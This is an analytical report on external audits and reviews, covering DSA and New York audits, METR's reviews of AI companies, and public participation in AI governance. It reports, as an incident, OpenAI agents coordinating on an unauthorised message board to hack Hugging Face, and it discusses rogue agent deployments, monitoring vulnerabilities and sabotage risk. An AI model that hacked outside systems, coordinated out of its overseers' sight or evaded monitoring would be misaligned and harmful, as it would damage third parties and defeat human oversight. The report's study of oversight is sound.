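The laws' differing scope probably explains most of the difference in how many audits appeared. All 19 services in the first DSA round published a report. Observers could tell that Temu and XNXX were missing from the second round because the Commission had published a list of every service that had to report. New York has no such list, but it could require every large employer to declare which hiring tools it uses and why any of them are exempt. An employer that declared nothing would then clearly be violating the law.

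Clear criteria make it easier for auditors to reach a firm conclusion, though not necessarily a useful one. DSA auditors consistently reached positive conclusions on the narrow duty to keep records of risk assessments, except for X's auditor, which couldn't verify that X had kept them. They were more cautious about the quality of the assessments. Even New York's simple formula caused confusion. An impact ratio can't exceed 1 if the auditor compares each group with the group that has the highest selection rate, yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1. Auditors in Illinois will have a harder task, because judging whether a developer has adequately controlled a catastrophic risk is much less clear-cut than calculating a selection rate.

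The access an auditor needs depends on those criteria. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that New York's rules leave auditors to decide how to access a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers usually rent their tools, so they may be unable to give an auditor the vendor's code or training data. For calculating impact ratios, this is less of a problem than missing data on applicants' sex and race. An Illinois auditor who has to check a developer's claims about models used internally will need much deeper access. A right to access only helps if refusing it has consequences. X's auditor, for example, never received an assessment it requested and could do little more than report this.

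Publication worked better in Europe because platforms must respond publicly to their auditors. Anyone can read why X rejected FTI's recommendations. New York has no central collection of audits, and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which made it hard to see whether a tool had improved. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcement agency, which would keep the old ones available.

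Enforcement was the weakest part of both systems. New York's department could impose only modest fines and rarely looked for violations. The Commission can impose very large fines, but it investigates slowly, and during an investigation many auditors stop giving opinions on the most important duties. Regulators could make this less common by requiring auditors to give an opinion on the evidence they have seen, and by protecting them from liability if they do so honestly. They could also require a company that drops a critical auditor to explain why, and let the auditor reply publicly.

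## Outside reviews of frontier AI companies

Illinois won't require audits of frontier developers until 2028, so outside reviewers mostly depend on developers to grant them inside access. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has published several reviews based on such access. Four of them, all from 2026, show how much the terms of access vary.

| Subject of the review | What METR saw | What the company could do to the text |
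|---|---|---|
| AI agents inside four companies (February to March) | The most capable internal models and non-public information | Leave silently, or redact its own non-public information |
| The hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents (August) | Six days of evidence at OpenAI's offices | Redact |
| Misalignment in Anthropic's risk report (October) | The risk report alone | Veto |
| Research speed at Anthropic (November) | Eleven weeks of internal data, plus about 15 interviews | Redact any non-public information |

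No law required any of these reviews, so each company chose to allow METR to review it. A company with a veto can block a review's publication. A right to redact gives the company less control, although the redacted review may no longer convince anyone.

### Four companies in one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It examined whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission.

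Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and shared information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

METR sorted the evidence into means (the harmful actions that agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the company's safeguards would let them succeed). It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would survive strong security and monitoring. It expected rogue deployments to become considerably harder to stop within months.

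The companies could not veto the public report, which METR called a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements that had required their approval. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. But any company could leave silently until it had approved the use of its information, and outsiders can't tell whether any did. If six companies had joined and two had left after reading harsh private reports, the public would have seen a report on only the remaining four, which might have looked better than the original six.

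METR also acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected what it wrote. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, tried to avoid inviting comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. Leaving out weak claims is normal editing, but the people who decide whether a claim is weak also know that it might annoy a company whose cooperation they need next year. METR stood by its conclusions but wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

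Smaller exercises produced findings that were easier for a company to act on. METR's *Updates* reports that a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI, published in October, also found new vulnerabilities. A company can fix a specific vulnerability in its monitoring, but it is much less clear how it should respond to a finding that its agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment.

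### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR also reviews reports in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its own models. An early example is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It gave METR both the full and the redacted drafts, so METR could see what the public version left out.

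METR (2026) then reviewed two versions of a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, one from 11 February and one from 3 March. It expected Anthropic to publish a version close to the second.

In another review that May, METR (2026) accepted one of Anthropic's conclusions but rejected the evidence for it. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. It relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, which METR criticised for its small sample and the framing of its questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic on this evidence alone. It agreed because evidence gathered since the model's release, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model couldn't do the research in question.

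METR expected Anthropic to revise this report too. These are some of the clearest signs that outside reviews have affected a frontier developer's actions, but the change was to a document, and Anthropic could correct every sentence METR objected to without altering the model or its safeguards.

Anthropic's next risk report, published in August 2026, raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR published its review of the report's section on this risk on 20 October. METR worked from the risk report alone, and Anthropic held a veto.

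The October review was harsh despite the veto. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training worked. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. One harsh review is only weak evidence that vetoes are harmless, because a review that a company had blocked might leave no public trace.

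### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because models that help build better models could improve faster than people learn to control them.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they reviewed data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

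The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analysis methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. It may have fallen because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would make 1.9 an overestimate, or because Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than its competitors do. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgment substantially uncertain.

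Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized METR's finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. That is broader than what METR found, because a company may speed up much less on work that is hard to specify or score.

#### Comparing the public and private versions

METR could also compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. Anthropic's public report in August described a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less sure in private. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2.

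METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. It suggested that calling this "roughly two" would have been more informative than calling it less than two. Although both descriptions are accurate, "roughly two" would have shown readers how close Anthropic was to a twofold acceleration.

In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report would have had little basis for saying so. This is good evidence that deeper access can change what a reviewer finds, at least when a company's public and private accounts differ.

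#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the missing information. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

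These terms are better than silent redaction because readers know how much of the argument they can't see. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read the same data differently, and nobody outside the two organisations can check.

Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is hard to assess because a company would want to keep research methods from competitors whether it feared the safety risks of a race to build powerful AI or wanted to win that race for commercial gain.

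#### Did the review contribute to Anthropic's declaration?

On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic declared that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The declaration appeared in an amended S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. Anthropic said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

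There is no direct evidence that METR's review contributed to Anthropic's declaration. The timing suggests it may have, and METR's findings would have made it awkward for Anthropic to keep saying "not yet". But Anthropic already had the underlying data and had taken the possibility seriously in its private August report. It also had a legal reason to be careful, because companies that mislead investors can be sued. It might have made the same declaration without METR.

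### A parliamentary committee asks for the missing evidence

Liam Byrne chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in Britain's House of Commons. On 27 November, he asked Anthropic in a letter to provide the complete assessment or justify each redaction by 4 December, according to Faisal (2026) in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*. METR's right to disclose redactions was useful because the committee would have had no particular reason to ask for the evidence if Anthropic had removed it silently.

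Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but refused to give the committee the full text. White gave one general reason rather than explaining each redaction, saying that the information was commercially very sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess.

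Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a second letter, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition before public safety.

The second request avoids most of Anthropic's stated objection. A document that the committee reads in private won't help other developers unless someone leaks it, and Anthropic has already trusted METR with the same information. The committee would still need technical advisers to interpret the evidence, and the public would have to rely on the committee's judgment as well as METR's.

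### The agents that breached Hugging Face

OpenAI let outside investigators in after its AI agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face in summer 2026. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but roughly 700 of them coordinated on an unauthorised shared message board and pursued goals that none could have achieved alone, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

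For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They investigated seven agreed questions about events between 26 June and 13 July, and did not query the main model involved.

Three people working eight-hour days for six days have about 12 minutes per agent at most, so they could read only a fraction of the material closely. Without querying the main model, they also couldn't rerun the episode under different conditions, such as without the message board, to see whether the agents still attacked. An investigation like this is therefore better at establishing what the agents did than why they did it.

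METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report said so. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gave her own views, not METR's, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She wrote that a careful reader of the report could interpret the incident about as well as she could, although the team had not published its prompts or code.

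METR could share most of its important evidence after six days at OpenAI, but not after eleven weeks at Anthropic. The most likely reason is that the two reviews covered different subjects. A record of misbehaving agents may embarrass a company, but evidence about how it speeds up its research is more useful to its competitors. If so, redaction rights will tend to weaken reviews of a company's rate of progress more than reviews of its accidents.

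*The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Basu, 2026) ranked the incident among the most consequential shocks in the history of AI. METR's president told a US Senate subcommittee about it on 30 September (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). According to Cotra, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that they had slowed reinforcement learning, a form of training based on rewards, to improve safety after a wave of such incidents.

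Slowing down training is a real and probably expensive change, but Cotra links it to the incidents themselves, and OpenAI knew what its agents had done before METR published anything. The investigation more clearly helped by giving senators and the public an account that didn't come only from OpenAI.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff, and committed Anthropic to the idea without waiting for other companies. Gyges (2026) quotes and attacks the pledge in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*.

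Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving such access to a team from METR. The team's six members use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its results, but Anthropic can still require it to redact certain sensitive findings. METR's staff had been working at Anthropic since August, so the November assessment began before Amodei's pledge.

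The main advantage of embedding evaluators in a company is that they don't have to know in advance what to ask for. Someone who visits for a week mostly sees what the company has prepared, while an evaluator who works there for months might hear an engineer complain about a skipped test, ask to see the records, and find out whether it happens often. Embedding is therefore better suited to checking claims that something doesn't exist. It won't remove every obstacle, since a model may behave differently when a company email address reveals who is testing it.

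Another evaluator can't repeat a review based on eleven weeks of conversations in an office as easily as it could rerun a benchmark and compare the scores. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face. Using several evaluators could bring in skills that METR lacks and make Anthropic less reliant on one organisation's judgment. It could also let the company favour whichever evaluator it finds easiest to work with, unless they all publish their findings.

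Other companies have promised less. According to Anthropic, it and other signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. An embedded team would satisfy that wording, but so might a few weeks of testing through an API. Companies have a mixed record on their 2023 promises to the White House, so there is reason to wait for evidence of what they do.

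### How independent is METR?

Anthropic wants its evaluators to be experts and to be independent, which includes not holding shares in the company they evaluate or depending on it financially or operationally. Gyges argues that METR isn't independent of Anthropic, has too few staff to oversee it, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away.

#### Social ties

METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Reviewers may be slower to suspect people they like, even when they are trying to be fair.

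METR's criticisms are some evidence against serious bias. It publicly faulted Anthropic's evidence or wording in May, October and November 2026, but each time it agreed with the company that the risk was low or very low. The published reviews don't show whether the risk was in fact low or METR found it easier to criticise an argument than to reject its conclusion. There would be stronger evidence against bias if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous and the company still let it publish that conclusion.

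#### Money

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment. This removes the most direct reason for leniency, which helped corrupt Gujarat's pollution audits. Anthropic did supply free tokens, the units in which AI companies sell use of their models. Bot Mutiny reports that METR used them mostly for data analysis. METR also uses tokens from AI companies for its research and engineering. Gyges replies that tokens worth millions of dollars are a form of payment.

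Gyges also traces some of METR's money to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving had funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and that programme gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that the money was meant for METR all along but admits having no proof. METR announced in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. A budget of that size makes METR less likely to need any one company's tokens, but the money can still come from people with a stake in the companies under review.

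#### Size and power

Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35, while Anthropic employs thousands. This difference in size is a serious objection to relying on METR to watch the whole company. It matters less for a single question, such as how fast research is speeding up, because a few skilled people with good data can find out a lot.

Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors is weakest on power. Bank supervisors work for the government and can't be dismissed by the bank, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access. METR also can't make Anthropic change a model or delay a release, and had earlier clarified that it didn't mean to claim to audit companies or provide meaningful oversight. Because Anthropic announced the arrangement publicly, it would find it harder to end quietly than the companies in the February pilot would have. But METR's account of that pilot suggests that an evaluator may soften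 its work to protect the relationship long before anyone threatens to end it.

Despite these objections, METR's reviews can be a useful source of information. METR can investigate a company, judge what it finds and publish part of it, but someone else, such as a regulator, a court or a large customer, has to make the company respond.

#### Letting others check the evaluator

Cotra answers the worry about friendly evaluators differently, arguing that if evaluators publish their evidence and explain their methods, outside scientists can see who did careful work and who was too generous. Cotra also thinks AI companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify, so evaluators should focus on producing new evidence about the risks.

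The investigation at OpenAI came fairly close to this standard. The November assessment didn't, because readers could see METR's main conclusions but not most of its best evidence. Redaction rights therefore weaken the best available safeguard against biased evaluators, even when METR discloses that a company has redacted material.

One remedy would be to give a second evaluator or a government body the full text and have it recheck part of the analysis, as engineers rechecked some of the auditors' readings in Gujarat. Companies would have some reason to object, since each additional reader increases the risk of a leak. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information either time.

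## Public participation in company and government decisions about AI

METR's evaluators are specialists who work inside AI companies with the companies' permission. Companies and public agencies have also asked people without special access how an AI system should behave, or whether to use one. The better measure of these participants' influence is whether they could block, delay or amend the decision, not how many took part, since an organiser can consult thousands of people and then do what it had already planned.

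### Rules for a chatbot, chosen by the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic was already training its Claude models with Constitutional AI, a method in which the developer writes a "constitution", a list of principles in ordinary language. A grader model compares pairs of possible answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and the model in training learns to give answers like the ones picked. Before this project, Anthropic's employees had chosen the principles.

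For the public version described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 people who roughly matched the US adult population in age, gender, income and region. Participants had to be somewhat familiar with generative AI because, in pilot runs without this requirement, people were often confused and wrote off-topic statements.

The participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The team supplied 21 statements to start with. Participants cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, which the organisers turned into training rules in four steps:

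1. The Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful or irrelevant statements, and requests that no training rule could satisfy. This left 275 statements.
2. The researchers kept the statements with the broadest support, until they had 95 distinct ideas. Anthropic's own constitution contained the same number.
3. They merged statements that said nearly the same thing.
4. They reworded the results as instructions to the grader. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

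The second step did not simply count votes. Polis sorts people into opinion groups by how they vote, and it found two. The researchers estimated the share of each group that agreed with a statement and multiplied the two shares:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

If 86% of each group supports a statement, it scores 0.86 × 0.86, or 0.74. If 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one support another statement, it scores only 0.67, although about 86% of all participants support it too. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the first statement would have become a rule.

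*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process involves a kind of majority rule. The formula partly avoids this problem, because a large group can't simply outvote a smaller one. But it protects only the groups that Polis detects. If 10% of each group opposed a statement, the statement would still score 0.81 and become a rule, even if that 10% were the people most affected.

The formula also removed the most divisive statements, including one that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare. Leaving both out is reasonable if the aim is a list most people can accept. But a chatbot will still face conflicts between individual rights and the common good, and the researchers left such trade-offs to the model.

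#### How the model differed

Huang and colleagues trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described what the chatbot should do than what it should avoid.

The two models did equally well on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability. People who compared the two models found them about equally helpful but slightly preferred the standard model for harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

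Some answers differed more noticeably. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists accept that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. But the public's model seemed to decline political opinion questions more often, probably because its rules stressed impartiality.

These results show that public input can change a model without making it less capable. They are weaker evidence that the model did what the public wanted, because no test directly measured whether it followed its constitution. The researchers also used the same training prompts for both models, so some of the public's principles may rarely have applied during training.

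#### Who decided what to use

Participants proposed and voted on rules, but the organisers chose the participants, the moderation criteria, the cut-off and the final wording. Anthropic's post about the project, *Collective Constitutional AI*, discloses these choices in unusual detail. For example, moderators removed a statement that people with a criminal record should not have access to AI, and Anthropic acknowledged that reasonable people could disagree with such decisions. The organisers also took for granted that there would be a chatbot when they invited people to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!"

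The model trained on the public's constitution was a research model, but public input reached a product in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3. *The Claude 3 Model Family* reports that Anthropic added one principle from the project to Claude's constitution, which tells Claude to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. This is good evidence that public input changed how a company trained a widely used model. Anthropic credits the principle with reducing stereotype bias, but the published experiment compared two whole constitutions, so it can't show the effect of a single principle.

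About half of the public's ideas were new to Anthropic's constitution, but the company reported adding only one principle. Participants had no right to make it adopt the others.

They had no lasting role either. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution, as Fortune (2026) reported. It replaced the list of separate principles with a long explanation of the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Anthropic said it had sought feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, and expected to keep consulting specialists in fields such as law, philosophy and theology, but it didn't mention a new public vote. Experts may well give more useful comments on a long philosophical document than a random sample of adults, but they don't represent the public.

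### OpenAI's surveys and Meta's forums

OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI ran pilot studies with around 1,000 people before carrying out the survey described in its *Collective alignment* (2025). In the survey, about 1,000 people living in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each prompt, and explained their choice.

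OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The people and the AI agreed about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The AI had earlier learned from data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may reflect that training rather than the text of the Spec.

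Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. One researcher inferred from participants' comments that they would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

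OpenAI had a serious reason for not adopting every popular preference. Participants judged one conversation at a time, but an answer that is harmless in one conversation can be dangerous when repeated across millions. For example, a voter might reasonably want help with a persuasive political message, but a campaign could use the same feature to manipulate people on a large scale. However, a company could use this argument to reject almost any public preference. Participants could have considered the risk themselves if OpenAI had explained it and given them time to discuss it.

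OpenAI changed the Model Spec in response to the survey, but this did not necessarily change its models. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company usually aims to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, and training can lag behind. Staff from across the company approve the final text. OpenAI published no comparison of a deployed model before and after the survey's changes, so it is unclear what users gained from them.

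In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum on AI chatbots for more than 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants read briefing material, discussed it in small groups and put questions to experts. The organisers surveyed them before and after, a method that can show how opinions change when people learn more. Meta kept the right to decide what to do, and the published results covered participants' opinions but did not identify a Meta model that had changed because of them.

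### Do official records filter out objections?

Public participation matters more when governments use AI than when companies do, because people can usually avoid a chatbot they dislike but a family can't choose a different child-welfare agency. Governments therefore also have more reason to show that the public participated.

In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) argue that the way agencies record participation weakens it. An agency can easily document the number of meetings it held or a comment about data security, but it has no obvious place to record a demand that it not use the system at all. Pandey and Saxena argue that such demands, which would limit the agency's power most, tend to disappear from the record. They call this the "legibility trap" and think it can occur even when officials are sincere.

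They studied 22 documents about a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, police cameras in Detroit and a surveillance ordinance in Oakland, California. Both researchers coded each document for five things:

- whether residents speak in their own words, through a paraphrase or not at all
- how the document describes what they contributed
- how it justifies the decision
- where residents' views appear in it
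- what residents said elsewhere that it leaves out

#### Allegheny County

Since August 2016, Allegheny County has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to score families when someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect. Staff use the score to help decide whether to investigate. The county described community engagement as a priority and said it had held six meetings about the project. It also commissioned an ethical review and outside evaluations, which is more than many agencies do.

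Pandey and Saxena point out that the people named in the county's process evaluation were mostly professionals, such as caseworkers, service providers, advocacy groups and a family court judge. None of the documents they studied names affected families as participants. At the meetings, people asked whether the tool would collect new data, and presenters replied that it used only data the county already had. The documents don't show that the county considered a more basic objection, that the tool treats poverty as a sign of danger to children.

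The tool's developers had at least some access to families' views. Pandey and Saxena take the objection about poverty from a 2019 study based on research with affected families. Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the county's report on developing the tool, co-authored that study. An objection can therefore be missing from official documents even when people close to the project know about it.

Pandey and Saxena planned to include one community-written document for each system, but all eight they list for Allegheny are official documents or evaluations. From these, Pandey and Saxena can show that the documents don't mention families as participants, but they can't rule out that a family attended a meeting or raised the objection.

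Evaluations of the tool have mainly measured accuracy and racial disparities. One independent study found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity in investigation rates between Black and white children, and that staff reduced it to 9% by using their own judgment. Such measurements are useful, but they cannot settle whether a county should use poverty to predict abuse.

#### Detroit

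Detroit's police signed a contract for facial recognition software in 2017 and connected it to Project Green Light, a network of cameras at businesses. Pandey and Saxena write that this happened without public input or the city council's approval. Residents and civil rights groups campaigned against the software for years. In September 2020, Tawana Petty, one of the organisers, told the council that the city was using racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The council extended the contract. James Tate, a councilmember who supported it, argued that crime victims wanted the police to have every available tool.

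Pandey and Saxena interpret this as filtering, because the council treated a criticism of racial surveillance as one preference to weigh against another. But the council may have understood Petty and disagreed with her. The evidence comes from a report by the radio station WDET, not from official minutes, so a journalist chose which statements to include. The report is clear evidence that the opponents lost the vote, but much weaker evidence that the city's record-keeping contributed to their defeat.

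The campaign had some effect. During the dispute in 2019, the police adopted a policy that barred facial recognition on live video and limited searches to investigations of violent crimes and home invasions. In 2021, the council passed an ordinance requiring a public hearing and a council vote before the city acquires new surveillance technology. The ordinance lets the police act before the hearing and vote in "exigent circumstances", an exception that Petty criticised because the police would define it themselves.

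Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a false facial recognition match. He sued, and in a 2024 settlement the city agreed that police would not arrest anyone solely because of such a match. Earlier public testimony had not won this limit. People speaking at a council meeting had to persuade a majority, whereas a court could make the city respond to Williams's lawsuit.

#### Oakland

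Oakland residents gained more influence because they won a change in the law before the city made most of its later decisions about surveillance technology. In 2014, after protests, the city council scaled back a planned surveillance centre. Two years later it created a Privacy Advisory Commission of nine volunteers. Under a later ordinance, before the council approves surveillance technology, it must consider the commission's recommendation and find that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that civil liberties are protected.

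Pandey and Saxena contrast Oakland, where the law requires consultation before the city can go ahead, with Allegheny, where the county decided how to consult people and then reported that it had. They identify four useful features of Oakland's process: the law requires approval in advance, the reviewers are independent of the police, the city has to justify the technology, and reviews continue every year.

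The commission still only advises: it can delay a purchase while it reviews the proposal, but the elected council makes the decision. It has no full-time staff and depends on the departments it oversees for information. In 2021, the campaign group Secure Justice filed a lawsuit alleging that the police and the city attorney had failed to provide documents the commission had requested.

Oakland's council banned city departments from using facial recognition in 2019, which shows that a demand not to use a technology can succeed. Pandey and Saxena would attribute such results to legal power that residents built outside the police department, and their comparison is consistent with this. But Oakland also had experienced campaigners, lawyers and sympathetic councillors, so the same ordinance might achieve less elsewhere.

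#### How strong is the argument?

The three cases support a modest version of the argument, which is that official documents can make consultation look fuller than it was. Anyone judging an agency by its own reports should therefore check whether objections were left out. This matters particularly for the impact assessments that the EU's AI Act requires, since an agency could complete one without recording that anyone opposed the system.

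Pandey and Saxena's broader claim, that record-keeping explains why participation so often fails, is harder to establish. They chose cases to illustrate different forms of the problem, and documents can't show what officials heard or why they made a decision. Participants' lack of power is a simpler explanation. If Detroit had recorded every word of Petty's testimony in its contract file, the council could still have voted the same way.

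They say that one well-designed consultation would disprove their theory if it made a deployed public system accountable without outside legal authority. This test may be too strict for both sides. In Arnstein's Denver example, planners changed a programme after consultation alone. Officials do sometimes listen, but such cases don't show that people can rely on them to.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

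Amsterdam developed a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. The city's experience helps distinguish the effect of objecting to the model from the effect of testing it. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw investigated the project in 2025 with the city's cooperation.

To try to make the model fair, the city left out characteristics such as nationality and gender, tested for bias, and corrected the training data after finding that an early version wrongly flagged too many applicants with a migration background. It also consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates.

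The Participation Council opposed the model because its members objected to using an algorithm to look for suspects among people asking for help. Better training data could not resolve that objection. The city still tested the model on real applications in 2023.

In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women too often, so its bias had changed direction. It also flagged more people than the city had hoped and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the project that November.

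The order of events suggests that the test results were decisive. The council's objection didn't prevent the pilot, and the city would probably have continued if the model had worked well. The council may still have made officials more cautious about the results. It was also right to doubt the model, although its main objection would have applied to an accurate model too.

This partly supports Pandey and Saxena. Officials could act on an error rate much more easily than on a claim that the whole project was wrong. But the objection had not disappeared. Officials knew about it, and the Participation Council could not stop them.

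### Drafting the EU's code of practice

Participants with very unequal power took part in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act, including the duty to control serious risks from the most capable models. Nearly 1,000 participants, including AI companies, researchers, authors' organisations and civil society groups, joined the process, which began in September 2024. Independent experts chaired four working groups and published three drafts for comment before the final version appeared in July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline.

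Companies that develop general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the chairs. There is a practical case for this, since the companies know how they train and test their models and would have to follow the code. But Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, complained that the workshops gave large technology companies privileged access. Most other participants had to rely on written comments and large online meetings, where they could do little more than submit questions and vote on which ones the chairs should answer.

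Civil society groups also objected to the code's content. Early drafts listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the systemic risks that developers had to assess, but the third draft moved it to a list of risks for them to consider. The final code singles out four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, left the process in protest because it thought the drafts did too little to protect reliable information.

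Companies complained that the code demanded too much. Meta refused to sign it, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Google signed but warned that the rules could slow AI development in Europe. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

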